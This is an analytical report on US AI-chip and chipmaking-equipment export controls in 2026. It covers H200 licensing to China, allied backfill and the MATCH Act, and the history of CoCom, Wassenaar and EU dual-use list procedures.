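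BIS also requires applicants to show that the sale won't reduce chip production for American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chip, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). BIS can verify the laboratory test fairly easily, but for the other two conditions it has to rely largely on what Nvidia knows about its production plans and what the buyer discloses about its customers.

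Nvidia tried to influence the licence conditions. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays a Semafor report, describes a January call between Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and more than a dozen officials. Teter told them that he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang about the issue and that the President wanted it to "go fast". Nvidia opposed a requirement that sellers know a buyer's cloud customers before shipping, and it wanted buyer vetting to start at tens of thousands of chips instead of a few thousand. BIS said that it routinely discusses licence conditions with companies and that Commerce, State, Defense and Energy all sign off on the final versions.

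In November 2026, The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Stanciuc (2026), who had not independently verified the report, writes in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that two of The Information's three sources said Kessler had told staff in some cases to approve sales over other departments' objections.

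Even if the sources are right, Kessler didn't necessarily break the rules, because the Operating Committee's chair may approve a sale that other departments oppose. It matters more whether those departments had a real chance to appeal. Their final appeal would have gone to the President, who had already publicly promised the sales.

BIS is supposed to consider the reliability of each party to a sale. By July 2026 the approved buyers included a unit of ZTE, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American equipment to Iran. Commerce may have had good reasons to approve the sale, but licensing files are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how it weighed that record.

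On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal". Sales then picked up, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. That figure covers all Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

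About 600,000 H200s were also waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If Nvidia had booked all of them as sales that quarter, they would have sold for at most $4,000 each, far below an H200's price. So either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of them as sold, or the reported number is too high.

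On 17 November, five days after Huang resigned, interim chief executive Colette Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. The President had quickly allowed exports to China, but Beijing and Nvidia largely determined how many chips were shipped.

Trump had more trouble getting Commerce to tighten controls. Caputo and Curi (2026), citing six sources in *Scoop*, reported that in May, in August and on 5 November he approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. By 11 November Commerce still hadn't acted. According to the sources, Lutnick left the 5 November meeting offering to "develop some options". Commerce didn't immediately comment on these claims. The sources seem to be Lutnick's opponents, but the dates fit the long gap in Entity List additions. The President could get quick action, but apparently only when Commerce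 agreed with him.

### Approving whole buyers and countries

Reviewing each sale takes a lot of work when one buyer wants tens of thousands of chips a year. BIS can instead approve a foreign site in advance as a "validated end user", so that it can receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS extended this programme to data centres in 2024. When it withdrew the status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip plants in China in August 2025, it expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year as a result. It later gave the companies annual approvals.

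The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia go further, because governments negotiate them. In May 2025 Trump announced plans in Abu Dhabi for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, and press reports said the Emirates might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Diffusion Rule would have capped the country at about 49,900 H200s over three years. The Emirati government promised to invest in American data centres and to bring its security rules closer to those of the United States. Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with Washington in November 2025.

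At first Commerce still used licences to carry out these agreements. In November 2025 it authorised G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, with security and reporting conditions. In July 2026 the administration loosened its controls on the UAE, making it easier to export AI chips, military equipment and satellites there, according to AsiaOne.

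An agreement can include a promise from the host government, which an exporter can't provide. Only that government has the power to send inspectors into the data centre. But the governments of the UAE and Saudi Arabia are closely tied to the buyers they vouch for. The UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairs G42, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain. Officials in either country might hesitate to report a violation by these companies.

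But both governments want a steady supply of newer chips, which gives them a strong reason to keep their promises as long as Washington can withhold the next shipment. Licensing the chips in batches under an agreement therefore seems safer than exempting a country from licences, even a friendly one. Approval of each batch could depend on an inspection of the previous one. Promises of investment in the United States shouldn't count in that review, for the same reason that a share of revenue shouldn't.

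### Who should decide

Career licensing officers are best placed to decide ordinary applications. They have the exporter's file, past licences and the results of checks abroad, and they gain nothing from a sale. But they work slowly when they are short of staff, and they answer to an Under Secretary who can tell them what to approve.

The BIS License Administration Enhancement Act, a bill by Senators Cramer and Kim, addresses the shortage of expertise. It would increase BIS's funding, and its advisory committees would cover subjects from chips and AI to robotics and aerospace, according to Bennet. Commerce would also have 120 days to review a 2025 rule against AI chip smuggling and report to Congress. The money could help with the backlog if BIS spent it on licensing officers. The committees would help less, because outside advisers can't process applications. Many people who know the chips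 well also work for companies that sell them, and non-disclosure agreements and three-year terms would limit that conflict of interest without removing it. None of these provisions would change the Operating Committee or stop officials from putting applications on hold.

When several departments vote on an application, Defense contributes its knowledge of military uses and State its knowledge of the buyer's government. Voting also makes it harder for one department to put trade first, but it can delay decisions. In the example above, the dispute added 51 days to a case that BIS could otherwise have decided on day 39. That delay is reasonable for a large sale of AI chips to China, but not for a routine order of spare parts.

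The President should decide broad questions, such as whether China may buy a particular generation of chips, because they involve trade and diplomacy as well as security, and because voters can hold him responsible for the answer. He is a poor judge of individual licences because he doesn't have the application file, and because the company with the best access to him can get its application decided first. Congress should make the ban on licence fees cover any payment a company offers in return for a licence, whatever the administration calls it.

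The most useful change to the procedure would be to replace the Operating Committee chair's decision with a majority vote of the four departments, and to treat a tie as a refusal when the buyer is Chinese. Commerce could still appeal, but it would have to defend the sale to the other departments instead of leaving them to organise an appeal in five days. A President determined to approve a sale could still do so, but there would be a record of which departments had opposed it.

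BIS should also report to Congress every quarter how many applications have passed 90 days, how many are on hold, and how often Commerce has approved a sale over an objection. The responsible committees can already request licensing information (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*), but the figures on the 879,000 chips became public only in November, six months after the period they covered. Quarterly totals would not reveal any company's secrets, and they would have let Congress check within months whether approvals over objections were rising.

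## Getting allied governments to adopt matching rules

Refusing an export licence keeps a type of chipmaking machine out of China only if nobody else sells China a similar one. American companies make many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, but Tokyo Electron in Japan makes competing ones. No American company makes the advanced lithography machines that print the circuits. ASML in the Netherlands dominates that market, with Nikon of Japan far behind. The United States therefore needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation, or some way to apply its own law to Dutch and Japanese machines.

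### How a control leaks

If BIS stops the American company Lam Research from selling an etching machine to a Chinese chipmaker, the chipmaker may order one from Tokyo Electron instead. The backfill rate is the share of blocked sales that go to foreign suppliers.

Suppose Chinese chipmakers buy 100 etching machines a year at $10 million each, 60 from country A and 40 from country B. Country A then bans its sales to them, but country B does not.

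| Backfill rate | Machines China still gets | Machines China loses | Change in A's sales | Change in B's sales | Sales B would lose by joining the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 60 | −$600 million | None | $400 million |
| 50% | 70 | 30 | −$600 million | +$300 million | $700 million |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | −$600 million | +$600 million | $1,000 million |

Country A's companies lose $600 million in sales whatever the backfill rate, but the country keeps fewer machines out of China as the rate rises. With no backfill, the companies lose $10 million in sales for each machine kept out. At 50% they lose $20 million per machine, and at 100% they lose the $600 million without any machines being kept out.

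The last column shows why allies are harder to persuade later. The more business B's companies have gained, the more B loses by joining, so A does best to get B's agreement before announcing its own ban.

The example assumes that B's machines are as good as A's and that B's factories have spare capacity. It also leaves out China's own toolmakers. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that their share of tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter this year. No agreement among allies can prevent Chinese chipmakers from switching to domestic tools, and a complete allied ban would probably speed up the switch.

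### The equipment controls from 2022 to 2024

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) drafted the first broad controls. They required licences to send listed machines to China, and to send nearly any American item to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. American citizens and companies also needed licences to help such plants, and American toolmakers soon withdrew their service engineers. The rules did not cover Dutch or Japanese machines with little American content.

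Officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023. They never published a text, and each government then wrote its own rules.

Japan's trade ministry, METI, added 23 types of equipment to its control list, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The rules took effect on 23 July 2023. They don't name China, but exporters need an individual licence to ship the equipment there. Shipments to 42 friendly countries and regions have an easier procedure.

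The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs drafted a national export control regulation that took effect on 1 September 2023. It covers some deposition tools and ASML's better immersion machines, from the model NXT:2000i upwards. These machines shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water to print finer patterns. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, out of China since 2019.

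In October 2023, BIS went further than the Dutch government by claiming authority over two older ASML immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for advanced Chinese plants. It set the de minimis share at zero, so any US content brought a machine under its rules, but it exempted machines from any country that controlled them itself. For almost ten months, ASML needed US permission to send these Dutch machines to certain Chinese customers.

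In September 2024 the Dutch government added the two models to its own regulation, and ASML announced that it would now apply to The Hague for licences to export them. In April 2025 the government also added some measuring and inspection equipment.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its authority to many more foreign-made chipmaking machines. It exempted shipments from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. An American company can therefore need a US licence to sell a machine assembled in Malaysia, while Tokyo Electron can make the same sale from Japan without one. The exemption depends mainly on the country a machine ships from, so an exempt country keeps it even if its firms sell to a Chinese company that the United States has blacklisted.

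The three sets of rules still differ on machines, buyers and servicing.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Long list, and most American items if the buyer is an advanced Chinese plant | EUV and most immersion lithography, some deposition and inspection tools | 23 types of equipment |
| Blacklisted Chinese buyers | Entity List, with many chipmakers and toolmakers | No general public list | Foreign End User List, mainly about weapons |
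| Servicing machines in advanced Chinese plants | Prohibited for American toolmakers | Allowed | Allowed |

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the difference between US and allied rules on servicing chipmaking tools a major gap. The US firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can't service their tools in Chinese plants known to make advanced chips, but the Dutch firm ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron can, even if they could no longer sell the same machine there.

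Chipmaking machines need regular calibration, new parts and software updates. Chinese plants own at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number in late 2023, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times. A ban on new sales leaves these machines running. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses its DUV machines to make Huawei's AI processors. Industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times say about 40% of the chips on a wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80%. Poorer maintenance would probably reduce that yield further, so servicing may now matter more for AI chips than any new sale.

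### How much backfill there has been

Chinese companies accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. China's share of ASML's total net sales, which include servicing, was 29.1% in 2025 and 19% in the first nine months of 2026. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from roughly a quarter in the year ending March 2023 to more than 40% the following year.

Most of the increase in these figures probably wasn't backfill, though it looks like it. ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so it took no sales from one. Its Chinese customers had ordered many of the machines earlier and had good reason to stock up before the Dutch rules tightened.

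Tokyo Electron competes with American companies, but China's share of revenue also rose at two of them between their 2023 and 2024 financial years, from 27% to 37% at Applied Materials and from 26% to 42% at Lam Research. If Japanese sales had mostly replaced American ones, those shares should have fallen. The better explanation is that China was building many plants for older chips, which American companies could still supply.

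Backfill is more plausible at the plants that American companies can't supply. In October 2025 the House committee on China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. It found that differences between the American, Dutch and Japanese rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not. The total doesn't show how many of the foreign toolmakers' sales an American company would otherwise have made.

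Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that when Washington restricted a Chinese customer, its American suppliers lost business and, in total, about $130 billion in market value. As the $600 million example shows, losses like these could occur at any backfill rate. Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of that rate, which would require machine-by-machine records of what each Chinese plant bought and from whom. The evidence suggests some backfill at restricted plants and a serious gap in servicing, but it doesn't support claims that allied companies have replaced most of what American companies lost.

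### What the MATCH Act would require of allies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would set a deadline for resolving the differences between US and allied controls. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House in April 2026, and Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim led a bipartisan Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill that month. Mast, the committee's chairman, argued in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these chipmaking tools China couldn't make its own advanced chips, probably for years.

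The defence act's final wording isn't public yet, so the most recent full text is the amendment Baumgartner offered in the U.S. House of Representatives in June. Suppose the President signs that version on 20 December 2026.

| Days | Date | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 December 2026 | Talks with allies begin |
| 90 | 20 March 2027 | US officials finish identifying the machines and Chinese plants to control |
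| 120 | 19 April 2027 | They report to Congress on the talks |
| 240 | 17 August 2027 | They certify that all allied suppliers have matching controls, or list those that don't |
| 300 | 16 October 2027 | Last possible date, if Commerce uses a single 60-day extension |

An ally would have to control, among other things, sales of "key chokepoint" machines to anywhere in China, with a presumption that it will refuse them. A machine counts as a chokepoint if no country of concern makes a comparable one in high volume. The list of chokepoint machines must include everything in entries 3B001 and 3B002, plus a further group of lithography machines that includes older immersion models.

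The ally would also have to control the sale of almost anything to "key" Chinese plants and require a licence for servicing there. The key plants are those that make advanced chips, and any facility of the restricted chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC or of a Chinese maker of chip equipment.

If an ally misses the deadline, Commerce must apply the same restrictions to that country's exports under American law. The text would let Commerce claim authority over any machine that contains a chip made with American technology or an American part, however small the part's share of the machine's value. Commerce could also restrict the supply of American components to the foreign manufacturer. BIS would write to the heads of the foreign toolmakers to explain their new obligations and the penalties.

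Commerce may lift the US controls once the ally complies, but must restore them within 60 days of a finding that the ally has materially weakened its rules, including in how it handles licences. Officials in Washington would therefore be judging Dutch licensing decisions until the law expired after five years.

The definition of an ally with obligations is broad, covering any country that makes key chokepoint equipment, including components. The text lists optics and lasers as components for officials to consider. Germany could qualify because Zeiss makes ASML's lenses and Trumpf makes lasers for ASML's EUV machines.

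The text also differs from earlier and rival versions:

- The US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), from April, let Commerce extend the deadline only if State, Defense and Energy agreed. The June text drops that condition, though Commerce must still coordinate with them. It also tells officials to consult allies on which machines to control.
- The Senate version gives allies 150 days, with an extension of up to 90, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. Its last possible date is therefore the House version's ordinary deadline.
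- The Senate version would also have had Commerce refuse licences for servicing. Eastland reports that the final bill softens the restriction, so that foreign companies need American permission to service restricted tools but don't face an outright ban.

Hindustan Times gives the allies' deadline as eight months, which matches the House version's 240 days. But even the House version leaves unclear whether Commerce should presume denial when it reviews servicing applications. It requires a licence for servicing without telling Commerce to refuse one. Yet officials must certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and the bill's preceding sentence describes a presumption of denial. The difference matters a great deal to ASML, and Congress could settle it by naming the standard.

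### How allies and toolmakers have responded

The Dutch government opposes the bill. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Dutch were focused on making sure it didn't pass. The foreign ministry holds that each country is responsible for its own security and export policy, and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, by which time Congress may already have voted.

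Germany has also objected, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should coordinate their controls rather than have them imposed, according to the Lithuanian broadcaster TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, complained that Washington wants to stop European machine sales while it lets American companies sell AI chips to China. He has a point, since BIS was approving AI chip sales to Chinese buyers while Congress was drafting the bill.

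Japan's government has said much less in public, although Tokyo Electron depends more on China than ASML does. Japan's relations with Beijing have been poor since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. The government may not want to be seen defending sales to China, or may prefer to let the Dutch make the argument. It could be pressing just as hard in private.

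ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That would be most or all of its business in China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act's restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines.

ASML has an obvious interest in that argument, and China has been trying to build its own lithography machines for years anyway. China still has no substitute proven for volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. A ban on immersion machines would therefore hurt Chinese chipmakers for some time.

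The warning is more convincing for servicing. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times, expects that if ASML had to leave China, its machines there would probably pass to a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. ASML's departure would also cut off the information its engineers get about how Chinese plants use the machines.

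The ban on new immersion machines anywhere in China would hurt industries well beyond AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it couldn't expand that production without such machines. Supporters of a countrywide ban can answer that one company may run plants for both car chips and AI processors, as SMIC does, and that a machine sold for the first can end up making the second. That is a good reason to refuse sales to SMIC, but a weaker reason to refuse sales to every Chinese chipmaker.

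### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea makes chip equipment too, though its largest stake is in memory chips. Samsung's big plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's plants in Wuxi and Dalian all need American machines and parts. Seoul has therefore worked harder to secure permission for those plants than to write controls that match Washington's. When BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, it relied on its own extraterritorial rule to cover Samsung and SK Hynix, and the Korean government said it expected little effect on Korean companies.

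The June MATCH text would exempt these plants from its countrywide ban, because it leaves out existing factories that still have an owner from outside the countries of concern. TSMC's plant in Nanjing would be exempt too. But South Korea would have to adopt matching controls if US officials decided that one of its toolmakers made chokepoint equipment. Its companies would then face the same 240-day deadline as ASML, without the years of negotiation that the Dutch have had.

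Taiwan matters mostly because TSMC makes the chips. It has long restricted the technology its chipmakers may take to China, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies that exporters need a permit to supply. Taiwan's rules on Chinese buyers are now closer to the American list than the Dutch rules are. But it still isn't among the 33 exempt countries, so its toolmakers can need both a US and a Taiwanese licence. Washington could reward the 2025 listing by exempting Taiwan for the goods and buyers Taiwan now controls, and offer South Korea the same terms.

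### Negotiation, extraterritorial rules or a threat

Controls are easiest to enforce when they are written into allied law. Dutch customs officers can stop a machine before it leaves the country, Dutch prosecutors can demand ASML's records, and the ministry that decides the licence can call in the company's engineers. Allied governments can also move fairly quickly once they agree. Japan's rules took effect 177 days after the understanding of January 2023, and the Dutch rules took effect after 217 days. Both governments would have met the House's 240-day deadline but missed the Senate's basic deadline of 150 days.

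But negotiations have been slow to close the remaining gaps. American toolmakers stopped servicing advanced Chinese plants in October 2022, and four years later their Dutch and Japanese competitors are still allowed to service them. ASML is the Netherlands' most valuable company, so restricting it does a Dutch minister serious political damage at home. Europeans also worry more about Russia than about China, which makes it harder to agree on a shared list.

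American extraterritorial rules avoid the wait for allied governments to act, and Washington has strong leverage over ASML in particular. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, makes light sources for its lithography machines. ASML would probably obey a US order even if the Dutch government said it didn't have to, because it couldn't easily build machines without American parts.

The rules would work less well over time. BIS officers can't enter a factory in Veldhoven without Dutch consent, and BIS is already short of licensing staff, who would have to learn another country's industry. Foreign toolmakers would also have a reason to replace American components where they could, as Thales Alenia Space did with satellites. The bill tries to prevent this by covering foreign chips made with American technology, so it would be hard to escape, but even a partial shift would reduce American suppliers'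 sales and some of Washington's leverage.

The record of the last few years best supports using extraterritorial rules as a threat that an ally can remove by adopting its own controls. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over the two older ASML models but left an exception for countries with their own controls. Less than a year later the Dutch government added both models to its controls and regained the right to decide the licences. It described this as its own security decision, so the sequence doesn't prove that the threat caused it. The sequence does show that an American rule can be written so that an ally gains something by taking over the licensing.

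Washington has also succeeded without a legal threat. In 2019 it couldn't simply block the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, because the machine contained too little American technology. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a piece in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, and the licence lapsed. That approach worked for one type of machine and one licence, but would be harder to repeat for hundreds of installed machines.

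The newsletter uses the episode to argue that Congress should leave the threat to the President, who can trade concessions that a statute would forbid. The House text does bar Commerce from using its extension to accept weaker allied rules. But a President's threat persuades allies only if they expect him to carry it out. According to ChinaTalk, US controls on chips and chipmaking equipment haven't changed substantively since December 2024, and the administration has considered loosening them. The Dutch government could reasonably have concluded that it had little to fear until Congress acted.

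Congress therefore has a good case for putting the deadline in law, and the House version's 240 days is long enough. The all-or-nothing test is harder to defend. If the Netherlands required licences for servicing at advanced Chinese plants but still allowed some immersion sales to makers of car chips, US officials would have to put it on the same list as a country that had done nothing, unless they found that its rules had "the same practical effect". A better text would let officials certify each type of control separately, so that an ally kept authority over the controls it had matched and American law covered only the rest.

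The Netherlands and Japan should write and enforce the rules for their own companies, with State leading the talks and BIS supplying the technical list. The talks should start with servicing at the plants that make AI chips, where the gap between U.S. and allied rules is widest and restrictions would cost toolmakers less than a countrywide ban. The administration would also find it easier to ask this of the Dutch government if it stopped approving H200 sales to the companies whose Chinese suppliers it wants ASML to stop serving.

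## What multilateral bodies can write and enforce

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached their 2023 understanding without a standing organisation. Governments have permanent bodies for coordinating export controls, but have used them mainly to agree on lists of goods. National governments still decide licences, search shipments and prosecute smugglers, even inside the European Union.

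Proposals for a stronger international body often treat writing export controls and enforcing them as one job. CoCom, the Cold War committee that many of them use as a model, could block a member's sale but had no customs officers or prosecutors of its own.

### CoCom's lists and its veto

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted Western trade with the Soviet bloc and China from 1949 until 1994. Its members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* calls it a "gentlemen's understanding" because they never signed a treaty. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, also describes it as informal. CoCom met in Paris and kept three lists, for weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with military uses.

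A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the committee for an exception, and every other member had to agree. A British or American objection could therefore stop West Germany from selling Moscow a listed computer. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to the National Academies, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union, but not to the rest of the bloc.

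The unanimity rule made CoCom strict about selling goods that its members had already agreed to control, but slow to control new ones, because one government could keep a new item off the lists.

CoCom's members also stood to gain easier trade in return. Tech Insider's *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, a 1988 press report, describes a plan to ease trade among countries with good controls. The plan could eventually have spared American exporters from needing 36,000 licences a year for CoCom countries and about 10,000 for other trusted countries, such as Sweden and Switzerland. Together, these made up about 44% of the 104,000 licences the United States had issued the year before.

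### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In April 1981 a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB arranged to buy four milling machines for $17.4 million from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba. The machines could shape submarine propellers up to 30 feet across, and smoother propellers make a submarine quieter. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls.

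CoCom's rules covered these machines, but the committee never had a chance to refuse the sale. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, was told that the machines were a simpler model outside the rules and that a civilian plant in Leningrad would use them to improve the electricity supply (King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case*). MITI allowed the export without checking whether this was true.

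In December 1985 a former employee of the trading company that handled the deal wrote to CoCom in Paris. CoCom had no investigators, so it passed the allegation to Tokyo, where MITI accepted the company's denial. The Japanese police made arrests only in 1987, after Washington pressed the case with its own evidence. By then Japan's three-year limit for prosecuting the main shipments had expired, and prosecutors could charge only later exports of parts and software. The court fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and gave two executives suspended sentences.

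Members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos outside the Capitol in July 1987, and some suggested punishing the Japanese government for failing to enforce its own law, as Bown (2023) recounts. Congress later imposed a three-year ban on imports from the two companies responsible. Japan raised the maximum prison term for such violations from one year to five and extended the time limit to five years. MITI said it would double its export-screening staff to 103.

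Most of the failure in the Toshiba-Kongsberg case happened in Tokyo, although *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) treats it as evidence of CoCom's shortcomings. CoCom's list covered the right machines and its veto would probably have worked, but both depended on Japan's trade ministry, MITI, noticing a false model number. An AI chip control regime would fail the same way if a member government accepted a false datasheet or a front company's address.

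### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its 17 members wanted Russia to join its successor and hoped to ease Russian access to high technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. In December 1995 they and other governments agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement. It is one of four informal groups that agree on guidelines for national export controls; the other three cover nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological goods.

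Wassenaar has 42 members, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, India, Russia and Ukraine. China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are not members. The members maintain a list of weapons and a list of dual-use goods, and each government decides how to put them into its own law. C4ISRNET's *Adopt a treaty for semiconductor export control* (2024) points out that members can't veto each other's exports. If members disagree about a sale, the exporting country therefore decides, whereas in CoCom a disagreement stopped the sale.

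Members can still veto changes to the lists. Russia and a few other states have blocked additions since 2022, according to Covington's *US implements plurilateral export controls framework and additional controls* (2024). Removing Russia would make it easier to list quantum computers and other items that most members want to control. It would help less with controls aimed at China. SIA (2022), the American chip industry's association, argued that many governments don't share US concerns about particular countries, and that most would see such controls as outside the regime's purpose.

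The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes to controls on lasers, cameras, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment, but does not mention AI chips or chipmaking machines. One of the regime-agreed changes that the EU adopted this November did concern chips, but it loosened a control on converters that turn analogue signals into digital ones. The next plenary is due in Vienna this month, with South Korea chairing.

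South Korea added advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to its own list on 1 September 2026. *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), by the Korean law firm Yulchon, counts them among about 80 updates from the four regimes. This seems to conflict with the EU's position that the regimes did not agree by consensus on its similar entries. More likely, South Korea adopted entries that its partners had coordinated outside the regimes.

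### How the EU amends its common list

Annex I to the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, lists more than 1,800 items that need a licence to leave the EU. The European Commission amends the annex through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects within two months. Either body can extend that period by two months.

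The Commission can amend the EU list only to reflect commitments that the member states have accepted under the regimes or a treaty. For years, a Russian veto in Vienna therefore also kept items off the EU list. In January 2024 the Commission proposed that the member states commit to controlling the blocked items anyway, so that it could add them. The governments first responded by asking for "further analysis", according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

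They made the commitment on 23 May 2025, and the first entries of this kind took effect on 15 November. They covered quantum computers and chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, among other things. A second set of commitments, on 15 April 2026, led to the update that took effect on 20 November. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes the additions:

- data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000, if their performance density is at least 5.92
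- deposition tools for the metals molybdenum and ruthenium, if they meet certain process conditions
- equipment for EUV lithography, including tools that inspect the masks
- two kinds of machine that clean single wafers

The rules took effect 176 days after the governments committed to them in the first case and 219 days after in the second, about as long as the Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 took. Getting the governments to commit took far longer. The EU's first threshold for AI chips came more than three years after BIS's, and its density test three years after the American one.

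The thresholds still don't match. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and an area of 1,000 square millimetres has a density of 5.0. BIS controls it under 3A090.a because its TPP is above 4,800, but the new EU entries don't cover it. The EU's equipment entries matter more than its chip entries because Europe has strong toolmakers and few AI chip designers.

The additions also tighten sanctions on Russia, because EU law bans exporting Annex I goods there. Russia can therefore lose access to EU supplies of an item even if it keeps that item off the Wassenaar list.

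A company might challenge the new entries in the EU's courts, which can review delegated acts. It could argue that a promise made because Wassenaar failed to agree isn't a commitment under Wassenaar. The Commission responds that the governments made these commitments as members of the arrangement. But Cyprus isn't a member and still has to apply the list.

The Commission's power to amend the annex runs for five years at a time and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. By December 2025 the Commission had used it seven times, six of them to update the list. The Commission had to report on the power nine months before the first period ended in September 2026, but the European Commission's *Delegation of power to adopt delegated acts conferred on the Commission* (2026) is dated 24 July, more than seven months late. That left Parliament and the Council only weeks to read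 it before the renewal.

### Licences and penalties in 27 countries

EU national authorities decide licences. In 2024 they issued 18,549 individual licences and refused 487 applications, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). If all the refusals concerned individual licences, the refusal rate was about 2.6%, close to the roughly 2% that BIS reported for 2023. China was the largest destination, with €9.6 billion, or 36% of the value of individual licences.

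Reported violations rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, and penalties from 122 to 144. The increase could reflect more smuggling, better detection or fuller reporting. The published totals combine the member states' figures, so outsiders can't tell which governments refuse many applications or which rarely punish anyone.

Each EU country sets its own penalties, and the regulation requires only that they be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Officials share information in an enforcement group, which met six times in 2024. Only Latvia, Romania, Italy, Slovenia and the Walloon region of Belgium used the Commission's shared licensing software that year.

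The regulation does limit how easily an exporter can shop around for a lenient government. Suppose Germany refuses to license a mask-inspection tool for a Chinese plant, and an Italian company then applies to sell the same plant an essentially identical tool. Italy must consult Germany before deciding. It can still approve the sale, which Germany could have blocked under CoCom, but it has to explain its decision to the other governments and the Commission.

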